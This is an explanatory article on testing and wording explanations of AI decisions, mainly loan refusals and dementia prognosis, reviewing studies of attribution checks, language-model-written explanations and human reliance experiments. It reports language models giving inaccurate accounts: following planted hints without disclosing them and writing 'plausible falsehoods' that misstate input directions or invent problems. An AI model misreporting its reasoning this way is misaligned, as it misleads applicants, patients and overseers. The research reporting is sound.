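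Herrewijnen and colleagues set simulatability aside in a footnote because, they say, it is rooted in the ideas of faithfulness and plausibility. This is a large omission, since simulatability is the test their objections weaken least. The other objections are good reasons to add controls and repeat runs, but they don't justify abandoning the tests, especially since Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

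### Matching the test to the claim

A company should choose tests that fit the claims in its explanation. Most explanations contain more than one kind of claim, so they need more than one test.

| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "We would have approved you at 26 percent" | Run the model on that application | Whether the applicant can change one figure without changing others |
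| "Debt payments were the main reason" | Deletion, after a randomisation test of the method | Whether another comparison would give another reason |
| "I relied only on the payslips and the repayment letter" | Hints planted where real documents arrive | Influences that nobody thought to plant |
| "Applicants like you are refused mainly because of debt" | Simulatability gain on similar real cases | The steps inside the model, and the cases in which the explanation misleads |
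| "I first corrected the debt figure, then recalculated the score" | Changes to the model's activations | Whether it works the same way on other files |

When an explanation fails a test, the tester should first check whether the test is at fault by repeating the runs, adding a control, and removing inputs together as well as one at a time. If the explanation still fails, the remedy depends on the claim being tested.

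If a reason fails the deletion test, rewording it won't help. The lender needs a different method of generating reasons, and should test the new method on applications that played no part in choosing it. If a lender tries ten methods on the same 50 applications and keeps the one that passes, that method may have passed by chance.

If a language model follows hints without disclosing them, removing the hints is safer than asking the model to disclose them. The lender can remove names and internal emails from the file before the model reads it. It can also run a sample of applications with and without that material and compare the recommendations, which reveals the influence even if the explanation doesn't mention it.

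If explanations don't help observers predict the model's behaviour, the lender should find out where they fail. For instance, they may work for ordinary applicants but mislead people about the self-employed. The lender could then withhold the explanations for that group and instead give counterfactuals that it has checked on the model.

Few companies can test claims about a model's internal steps, so most should leave these claims out. The calculation in the last row of the table would still be useful to a loan officer, who can check it against the file.

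Sometimes no available explanation will pass this check. If the law requires accurate reasons for the decision, the lender should then replace the model with a readable one, such as an explainable boosting machine (EBM).

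## Writing the explanation the user will read

An explanation can pass every test against the model and still become false when someone puts its numbers into words for the user. The refused applicant scored 65 points less than the average applicant. Income accounts for 40 of those points, debt payments for 15 and time in the job for 10. These figures are exact, but all the errors below could arise in describing them.

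### Six wording errors

The lender can put the first figure in plain words as "Your income of $40,000 earned you 40 points fewer than the average applicant's $50,000." "Your low income makes you likely to default" would be a claim about the applicant's life, which the formula can't support because it only awards points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists causal misreadings of attributions from published papers, including the claim that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. That is false for the loan formula, where income has an attribution of −40 but another $1,000 of income adds only 4 points.

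An attribution can also mislead readers who take it as a fact about the world. In a diabetes example in *cc-Shapley* (2026), standard Shapley values show high values of one input lowering the predicted risk, although that input doesn't protect anyone and only helps the model interpret another input. Yet *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) argues that an explanation must identify cause and effect, and that without them it is only a description. A writer can safely state causes inside the model, such as "each year in your job adds 10 points", because anyone with the model can test them, but a claim about why people in new jobs fail to repay needs separate evidence.

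"We refused your application because of your income" leaves out 25 of the 65 points. "Your income lowered your score most, followed by your debt payments and your time in the job" is only slightly longer. A lender that uses many inputs has to leave some out and should then say how much is missing. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, the top four factors made up 72 percent of the total attribution on average, and for the typical applicant it took six to reach 80 percent. A letter that cites that model's loan grade should also mention any past default behind it.

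"Your two years in your job counted against you" is true only in comparison with someone who has been in their job longer. The lender should write, "You have been in your job for two years, compared with an average of three among all applicants." The explanation must also use the comparison that produced the numbers. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) gives an example in which a language model compared an applicant's 48-month repayment period with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. The model had received those averages separately from the SHAP values, so nothing ensured that SHAP had used the same comparison. The invented lender would make this mistake if it wrote, "Your income is $12,000 below the average for approved applicants, which lowered your score by 40 points," because the correct figure for that comparison is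 48 points.

Rounding a limit can make an explanation false. "You would have qualified with debt payments of 26.7 percent of income" is wrong because the exact limit is 26⅔ percent, and at 26.7 percent the applicant would still have fallen short, with a score of 399.9. "26 percent or less" is safe. Predicted probabilities need even more caution. Pratama and Tseng's model gave one applicant a 94.02 percent chance of default, but changing the inputs by about 1 percent moved its predictions by an average of 8 percentage points. In a sample of 500, its probabilities differed from the actual default rates by about 12 points on average.

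"Stay in your job for another four years" may be accurate advice for a rejected loan applicant, but it is useless to someone who needs the loan this year. "You would have qualified with a salary of $47,000 from your current employer and the same debt payments" gives the applicant a specific salary to ask for. The past tense also avoids promising approval, since the lender may change its model before the applicant reapplies.

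An explanation should keep advice separate from reasons. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used language models to explain diabetes and stroke predictions to patients, doctors and data scientists. The patients' versions moved factors a patient could change, such as body mass index, up the ranking by an average of 0.6 places, and moved others, such as age, down by 0.3. The researchers consider this a legitimate adaptation. But a patient will probably take the first factor as the main reason, so it would be safer to give the real order and then list possible changes separately.

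The explanation "Our model considered your whole application and felt that your career was unsettled" describes a sum as if it were a person's judgment. An applicant who believes this explanation might send a letter about their career plans, which can't affect the score. "We calculated your score from your income, your debt payments and your time in your current job" is more accurate, and from it the applicant knows what to check.

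### When a language model writes the text

Lenders with complex models may want a language model to turn attributions into prose. Pratama and Tseng tried this with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. They gave it the four strongest factors and their directions, and told it to write two or three sentences without numbers. In the case they checked, an applicant earning $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The loan's size was by far the strongest reason for the high risk score, but Phi-2's explanation didn't mention it. The explanation attributed the score to the applicant's age, income and the loan's purpose, all of which had lowered the predicted risk.

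To measure an error rate, Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school admission. Each model received the three inputs with the largest SHAP values and had to explain them in at most 250 words. The table shows how often the explanations correctly stated an input's value, the direction of its effect and its place in the ranking.

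| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The explanations rarely omitted any of the top three inputs. In 86 percent of the direction errors, the text presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these errors "plausible falsehoods". The two smallest models misrepresented more than half of all favourable inputs in this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 misrepresented 3 percent. When all of a student's top inputs pointed towards passing, two of the models sometimes invented a problem, such as past difficulties for students who had never failed a class.

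Common sense is a poor guide for writing explanations because models often depart from it. In Pratama and Tseng's study, income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants examined and lowered it for the rest. The errors in explanations also affected women more than men. GPT-4o-mini described one to five years of work experience as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, although it had always helped the applicant. More women than men had that much experience, so the model correctly told 37 percent of women whether the most important input had helped or hurt them, compared with 70 percent of men.

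Hiding people's sex from the language model didn't prevent such errors. However, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given law school applicants' race, its explanations for 38 percent of non-white applicants included an assurance that race or gender had played no part, compared with 12 percent for white applicants. Explanations with this assurance covered fewer details of the applicant's record because the assurance took up space. Hiding protected characteristics mostly solved this problem.

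A program can catch some of these errors before anyone reads the text. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), a language model extracted the rank, direction and value that a text gave for each input. Simple rules compared these with the SHAP table and returned any errors to the model writing the text. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of texts containing errors fell from 30 in 100 to three after two revisions. The same checker guided the revisions and produced the final count, so that count leaves out any errors it missed. In versions that added an agent to improve the flow, the ranking of the inputs became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

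Fixed templates avoid much of this. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) had three language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages and used an attribution method to find the sentence that most influenced each answer. Another language model then tried to predict each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Showing the predictor the influential sentence in a fixed template raised the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while showing it a fluent rewrite raised the share by only about 2. The rewrite had to be one concise sentence, so it probably left out wording that the predictor needed.

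### The dementia reports

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) compared free prose, fixed fields and claim-by-claim checking on the same cases. The study used data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment. A model predicted who would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years from cognitive tests, demographic data, brain scans, spinal fluid and a genetic test. Many real patients lack some of these results, so Kamalov hid different combinations of the four costly tests and asked language models to explain the predictions to a doctor.

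The attributions were misleading before anyone put them into words. Missing results still affect a model, because its software has to fill or mark the gaps. Depending on how the software did this, between 12 and 23 percent of the total attribution went to tests with no results. One method, which filled gaps with average values, gave these tests 18 percent when Kamalov compared patients with a sample of real patients. The problem seemed to disappear when Kamalov used an average patient for the comparison, but only because the filled-in values were the same as that patient's.

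The language models wrote 51,200 reports about 40 of the patients under four sets of instructions. Each cell in the table gives the figure for three open Qwen models combined, followed by the figure for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Instructions | Missing tests acknowledged | Directions correct | Correct about whether a missing test would change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 48% / 90% | 87% / 99.9% | 39% / 17% |
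| Free prose, with the missing tests named | 88% / 88% | 88% / 99.9% | 27% / 6% |
| Fixed fields | 85% / 95% | 86% / 100% | 41% / 82% |
| Fixed fields and claim checking | 84% / 95% | 88% / 100% | 69% / 99.9% |

Naming the missing tests helped the Qwen models acknowledge them, and the models almost stopped citing them as evidence. But the instruction also led small models to report missing tests when the patient had a full set. The fixed fields eliminated this error, probably because a model could write "none". In free prose with the missing tests named, Claude had sounded more confident when the prediction was less certain, and the fixed fields corrected this too.

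The last column shows that instructions can't supply missing information. The attributions don't show how a missing test result would affect the prediction, so the language models guessed. The Qwen models mostly wrote that the test would change the prediction, and Claude mostly wrote that it wouldn't. Checking helped because Kamalov had the hidden results and could rerun the prediction with them. A clinic can't do this for a test the patient hasn't had, but it could run the model once with a positive result and once with a negative one, and report both predictions.

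Checking made the directions almost perfect by the checker's own measure but didn't improve them, because the checker missed most of them. It found 120 claims about direction or ranking in a sample of reports where a language model acting as judge found 8,615. In a separate set of 50 reports, a doctor-confirmed annotation identified wrong directions or misstated facts in 27, and the checker flagged none of them.

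Explanations often imply which way an input pushed the result without stating it in any single sentence. One of Musicco and colleagues' reports listed high blood pressure under a heading about why the model had predicted a stroke, although high blood pressure had lowered the prediction. A checker should therefore go through the inputs one by one and determine which way the text implies each pushed the result. The checker from He and Martens works this way, and so does the one Van den Bulck and colleagues used. When Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of their checker's results by hand, 94 were completely correct.

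Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricted prompts, fixed output structures and a verification step for any system that puts attributions into words. Pratama and Tseng's prompt was already restrictive, so restricting the prompt is not enough on its own. They suggest checking that the text mentions the strongest factor, names only the factors supplied and gives their directions correctly, and sending a fixed template if it fails. For a refusal letter with three or four reasons, a lender might as well use the template from the start.

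### Reasons chosen to mislead

A firm can also mislead people deliberately. Research that Pratama and Tseng cite showed that someone can manipulate both SHAP and LIME explanations, so a firm could present innocuous reasons for a model that relies on something else, such as ethnicity. Even if the firm supplied complete records and let an auditor reproduce every explanation, comparing the letters with the stored attributions wouldn't expose this, because the attributions would be misleading too.

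An auditor therefore needs independent access to:

- the model that makes the real decisions, including the steps that prepare its data, with permission to run it on any input
- past applications that the auditor selects, with the decisions the firm made
- the training data and a full list of inputs, including data that the firm collects but claims not to use
- enough information to apply other explanation methods and comparison groups

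The auditor can rerun past applications to check that the firm has handed over the right model, since the results should match the original decisions. The auditor can then change a suspected factor and see whether the output changes. A model can also rely on a stand-in for ethnicity, such as a postcode, so the auditor should compare decisions about real applicants from different ethnic groups who have similar finances.

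### One stored result for three readers

An honest lender still has to explain the same refusal to people who need different things. Musicco and colleagues store each prediction, its attributions and the meaning of each input in a fixed record, and generate every version of the explanation from it. Sharing a record doesn't guarantee that the versions are accurate. The versions for doctors and data scientists almost always gave the correct direction of an input's effect, but those for patients were right only 70 percent of the time by the same measure. Vaguer wording may explain part of the difference, but the simplest version may still need the most checking.

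For the invented lender, the auditor's version can be the stored record itself:

| Item | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused, 12 October 2026 |
| Model | Loan score, version 3.1; approval at 400 |
| Inputs and sources | Income $40,000 (payslips); debt payments $16,000, including $6,000 for a car loan (credit report, 28 August 2026); two years in job (application form) |
| Score | 360 |
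| Method | Shapley attribution, calculated exactly |
| Comparison group | Average applicant in 2025: $50,000, 35 percent, three years; score 425 |
| Attributions | Income −40, debt payments −15, time in job −10 |
| Changes tested | Debt payments $10,400: 402. Car loan removed: 405. Income $47,000, same employer: 406. Income $47,000, new employer: 386 |
| Texts | Template versions, results of checks, copies of what the applicant and the officer received |

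The applicant needs the reasons, the figures to check and something to do next. Apart from any standard legal wording, the notice could be this short:

> We have refused your loan application because you scored 360 points and we approve applications that score 400 or more. We calculated your score from three figures: an income of $40,000 a year, debt payments of $16,000 a year (including $6,000 for a car loan) and two years in your current job. Compared with the average applicant in 2025, your income lowered your score most, followed by your debt payments and then your time in the job. If any of these figures is wrong or out of date, you can call us, and a loan officer will check it and recalculate your score. You would have qualified with debt payments of $10,400 a year or less, or with an income of $47,000 from your current employer and the same debt payments.

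The loan officer has to decide whether to confirm the refusal, so the officer's note includes the points and draws attention to the figure most worth checking:

> The applicant scored 360, which is 40 below the threshold. The average applicant in 2025 scored 425. Income accounts for 40 points of the difference, debt payments for 15 and time in the job for 10. The first thing to check is the $16,000 debt figure, which comes from a credit report dated 28 August and includes $6,000 for a car loan. Without that loan, the score would be 405 and the applicant would qualify. At a salary of $47,000, the applicant would qualify with the current employer (406) but not with a new one (386). The score doesn't include savings or repayment history.

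Every number in the two texts comes from the record. The notice lists its reasons in the order of the attributions, and the two changes it suggests are ones the lender has tested on the model. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* recommends recording the attributions and thresholds behind each statement that a language model writes. The lender could do the same for its templates by linking each blank to an item in the record.

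The lender can reproduce this explanation from the model version, method, comparison group and date if it also keeps the inputs and the formula. A complex model requires more records. If SHAP used a random sample, the lender should store the sample, the software version and the random seed (the number that makes the software repeat its random choices). If a language model wrote the text, the lender should store the text as well as the model's version, prompt and settings, because the same prompt may not produce the same text again.

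Pratama and Tseng's own paper shows the value of such records. In an earlier draft, they reported that the top five inputs accounted for almost 75 percent of the total attribution, but recalculating from the stored values gave 67.4 percent. They couldn't run the most suitable test of whether their model beat its closest rival, because the records of the original experiment didn't include both models' individual scores.

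If the applicant finished repaying the car loan in September, they can see the mistake in the second paragraph of the notice. The officer can then correct the debt figure to $10,000, which raises the score to 405, and approve the loan. The lender should save the corrected score as a new record and keep the old one. Otherwise, an auditor will later find a refusal letter that doesn't match any stored score.

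## Testing whether people decide better with the explanation

Loan officers who read the note might not decide better than those who see only the score, even though the note gives accurate figures and points out the one most worth checking. They might skim it, or feel reassured and check less. To find out whether the note helps, the lender has to give it to some officers, show others only the score, and compare their decisions, a kind of test the BMW researchers didn't run.

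### Setting up the experiment

Suppose the lender uses a language model to read each applicant's documents and work out the debt figure. An officer then accepts the figure or enters a different one. The lender wants to know whether to show the model's explanation next to its figure.

The test needs files for which the lender already knows the right figure, including some that the model got wrong. If the model were right about every test file, an explanation that persuaded officers to accept anything would get a perfect score. The lender should use mistakes the model actually made, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. If the model is right nine times out of ten, an officer who works through 20 files will see only about two errors, so the lender should include extra files with errors and then adjust the results for the model's usual error rate. But people who keep finding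 errors probably become more careful, so officers may miss more at work than they did in the test.

The lender should randomly assign each officer to see the documents alone, the documents and the model's figure, or the documents, the figure and the explanation. The effect of the explanation is the difference in decision quality between the last two groups. The first group provides a baseline for judging whether the model helps at all.

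The lender should record how often officers accept correct outputs. It should separately record *error recovery*, the share of wrong outputs that officers reject and replace with the correct answer. If the model outputs 40 percent, the correct answer is 25 percent and the officer enters 30 percent, the officer has rejected the error but not recovered from it.

Asking people whether they trust a system can't replace these measurements. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people can trust a system too much because it usually agrees with them, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Seven studies reported an improvement from explanations and other aids, five reported harm, and six found no explicit effect.

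Small experiments can easily miss harm. The lender needs about 80 judgments of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in error recovery from 40 to 20 percent. It needs more if each officer makes several judgments, because one person's judgments tend to be similar.

Early experiments often seemed to show that explanations helped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often raised their scores. The AI would have scored even higher alone. The researchers chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 people to judge beer and book reviews and answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

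People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than people alone or the AI alone. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve their results further. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89 percent of the time without an explanation and 88 percent with one that argued for the AI's answer. Overall, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

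### What a missed error costs

Suppose the lender's model produces 100 debt figures, of which 90 are right. Without an explanation, officers accept 80 percent of the right figures and recover from 40 percent of the wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 90 percent of the right figures and recover from 20 percent of the wrong ones.

| Result per 100 outputs | Output alone | With explanation |
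|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 72 | 81 |
| Right outputs rejected | 18 | 9 |
| Errors corrected | 4 | 2 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 83 |

If the lender looked only at accuracy, it would conclude that the explanation had helped. But the explanation prevents nine wrong rejections at the price of two more missed errors. Let R be the cost of wrongly rejecting a right output and M the cost of missing an error. The explanation does harm when

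2M > 9R, or M > 4.5R

If each wrong rejection costs $200, for example, the explanation does harm once a missed error costs more than $900. Whether it does harm also depends on whose costs the lender counts. If a debt figure is too high, the lender may lose one customer's interest payments, while the applicant may lose a home.

For any explanation that raises acceptance and lowers error recovery, the break-even ratio is

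(share of outputs that are right × rise in acceptance) ÷ (share that are wrong × fall in recovery)

With the same two changes in behaviour, the ratio would be 2 if 80 percent of the outputs were right and 49.5 if 99 percent were. A persuasive explanation is therefore easier to justify for a more accurate model, as long as the remaining errors aren't unusually harmful and people don't check even less because the model is better.

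### Visual puzzles and legal reasoning

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on students with science and engineering backgrounds. In the first, 27 students solved up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer after each. The explanation was either a short text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the areas that had most affected another AI system's answer.

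The students' accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8 percent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 before, 3.61 after). The explanation raised it to 3.81, though their answers were no more accurate. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

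The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each group ten puzzles. One group had no AI and got 24.6 percent right. The others saw AI answers, six right and four wrong, and scored between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, with no significant differences among them. Students who read written explanations recovered from 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer, but the test across the four groups with AI fell just short of significance (p = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI systems, so the two groups may not have faced the same mistakes.

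Which format looks better depends on how many wrong answers the researchers include. Students shown explanations accepted 84.2 percent of the AI's right answers, and those shown probabilities accepted 75.8 percent. Because 40 percent of the AI's answers were wrong, the probability group was more accurate overall, at 60.5 percent versus 57.0 percent. If only 10 percent had been wrong and the students had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been more accurate, at 77.4 percent versus 72.0 percent.

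Probabilities can also help decide which answers a person needs to check. Cohen and colleagues applied a rule to answers they had already collected. It accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5 percent, higher than in any of the groups, but the rule still needs a test with new people.

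In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six. Students who saw only its answers got 48.5 percent right. Those who also read its explanations got 72.5 percent right and were the only group to beat the AI's own 60 percent. The explanations helped students both accept right answers (from 62.5 to 89.2 percent) and correct wrong ones (from 27.5 to 47.5 percent), though students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

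The gain in accuracy was clearly significant, but the gain in recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic for both, which is probably a copying error. Short explanations by human experts, from the study by Bansal and colleagues, led to 55.5 percent accuracy. Probabilities did no better than the answer alone, at 47.0 percent, perhaps because ChatGPT-5 was often very confident when it was wrong.

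The results may differ because a student can compare a written argument with a written question line by line, but has to translate text about a visual puzzle back into shapes. The experiments also used different AI systems and explanations, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't isolate the cause.

### Arguments for and against

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that most participants couldn't solve, so that participants would have to rely on the explanation. They showed each of 125 high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1 had answered half of the problems correctly and half incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right, with a different format for each of five groups of 25.

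The paper's main table gives people's accuracy and the share of right answers they accepted. Half of the answers were wrong, so the share of wrong answers people rejected is twice their accuracy minus the share of right answers they accepted. When people saw only the answer, they rejected 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7 percent of the wrong answers.

| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | "False trust" |
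|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.9% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 47.8% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 41.6% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest when people saw the answer alone, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Yet they conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone, and that these formats persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. False trust, as they define it, falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones.

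This is roughly what happened with the traces, which made people much more likely to accept right answers but hardly changed how often they rejected wrong ones. Another table in the paper gives rejection rates slightly different from those above, 45.8 percent for the answer alone and 46.0 percent for traces. In both tables, people rejected wrong answers less often with the one-sided argument than with the answer alone.

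Presenting arguments for and against was the only format that clearly looked better than the answer alone on both measures. The idea is promising, but the evidence is thin. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement in rejection amounts to six or seven judgments, which could easily be chance. Among people who said they already knew how to solve a problem, accuracy was lower with both arguments than with the answer alone (61.5 versus 80.0 percent), while among those who didn't know how, it was higher (56.7 versus 46.7 percent). These figures come from fractions of an already small sample.

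Bansal and colleagues had tried a similar idea. When the AI's confidence in its first choice was low, it also gave arguments for its second. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because it is easier to notice that an answer might be wrong than to find the right one.

Participants in the exam study also rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 percent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 percent of the traces, even though a different model had written the arguments afterwards to justify the answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time and were right in 55.8 percent of their judgments. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 35.6 percent of the time and were right in 66.7 percent. A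 company that chose the format users rated most helpful for understanding the model would have picked the one-sided arguments, which did worst at helping people reject errors.

### The formats people prefer

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared people's preferences for reasoning formats with their ability to find errors. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic, and show its reasoning in six formats. They kept only the problems it solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty participants looked for errors, reported the location of any they found, and later chose a favourite format.

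| Format | Favourite of | False alarms | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no requested steps | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

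People who saw the favourite format, a plan followed by a solution, located only 57.1 percent of the planted errors and raised many false alarms, meaning they reported errors in correct solutions. Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to locate, people most often chose the series of smaller problems. That was a reasonable choice for locating errors, but this format also had the most false alarms.

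Preferences were close, with 13 people favouring the plan and 11 favouring plain reasoning. The gap in false alarms between plain reasoning and the series of smaller problems might reflect the answers of three or four people, because each format had at most 50 judgments, divided between correct and altered solutions. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so a correct version could reveal an error in another. The results show that people's favourite format isn't necessarily the best for checking, but they don't reliably rank the six.

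Nobody in this study had to accept or reject an answer. A loan officer would have to work out the right figure as well as find the wrong step.

### Do persuasive explanations change decisions?

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations harm people's decisions more. Half of the 320 participants predicted whether someone earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o. Some saw only that, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each combination of task and explanation condition had 40 participants, who each made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

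People didn't follow the AI more often as the text became more persuasive, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly between styles (p = .44). The researchers had predicted that people would follow the AI more often and be less accurate. People did follow the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, but the effect was weaker with the extremely persuasive ones, possibly because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

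People's accuracy didn't rise, even though they followed a fairly accurate AI more often, which should normally raise it. A further analysis found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, so the explanations seem to have made people less able to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation.

The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared. A lender that measured only accuracy would miss this delay. The share of people who did better than the AI was 30.0 percent with the prediction alone, 31.2 percent with neutral explanations, and 22.5 and 23.8 percent with the two persuasive styles, but these differences weren't significant.

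The explanations could add little because people already had the facts about the person. The explanations could only interpret those facts, and GPT-4o could write an interpretation as easily for a wrong prediction as for a correct one.

### Sources, contradictions and quoted passages

An explanation can give people something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them answers from an invented AI called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

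With neither, people agreed with 78.2 percent of Theta's wrong answers. An explanation raised this to 82.8 percent, and sources without an explanation lowered it to 68.2 percent. With both, it was 76.9 percent, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit of the sources. Both additions raised agreement with right answers, from 67.2 percent to 78.2 percent with an explanation and 73.4 percent with sources. (People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones when they saw the answer alone because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

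Sources help only if people use them or notice when they are missing. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. Some participants said links alone made an answer seem more credible, which is a risk when the links don't support the answer.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident and appeared in only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. Still, a company that edits its model's explanations to read more smoothly may remove contradictions that would have alerted users to an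 error.

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how actionable each response was on a seven-point scale. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.91 to 5.32, although people's answers became less accurate. Asking users is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether an explanation is actionable.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues compared evidence and explanations more directly. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. About 30 percent of the facts were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read another AI's explanation of the answer without seeing the article. The figures in the first two columns are approximate and are calculated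 from the paper's reported acceptance and accuracy rates.

| Material shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Time per answer | Trust in the AI (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 74% | 46 seconds | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 81% | 33 seconds | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 40% | 25 seconds | 5.4 |

Overall accuracy in the three groups was 85.7, 83.1 and 80.8 percent, and the differences weren't statistically significant. But people who read an AI explanation caught only about half as many errors as those who read the paragraphs. They were also the fastest and trusted the AI most. The explanation group did badly partly because the researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. Something similar happens when a company asks a model to explain an output that the company assumes is right.

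For answers that combined information from several parts of an article, people seemed to do best with the full text rather than the paragraphs. The participants were members of the public with little reason to care about the articles, so people who check such data for a living might rely less on the explanations.

### When can people check an explanation?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. For example, if an AI draws a route through a maze, a person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Without the drawing, the person must either trust the AI that a route exists or solve the maze. A list of the features that led an AI to predict that a defendant will reoffend doesn't let people check the prediction in this way.

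Fok sorted 29 experimental comparisons by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without the explanation. This pattern fits the theory well, but the researchers who proposed the theory also decided which explanations allowed verification, and they could see the results when they did.

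*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately varied how hard it was to check the AI's answers. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help, and the researchers changed how hard the mazes were, how hard the explanations were to follow and how much a correct answer paid. Explanations reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted for hard mazes but not for easy ones, because checking a route through a hard maze took much less effort than finding one. People also accepted fewer errors when the explanations were easier to follow or the pay for accuracy was higher.

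Differences in how much effort checking takes would explain much of the other evidence. Readers can compare an extracted fact with a paragraph from an article in seconds, and they can notice that 213 million isn't two-thirds of 430 million without leaving the page. Using a source requires opening it, which most people didn't do. Participants who couldn't solve the exam problems had few ways to check a long trace.

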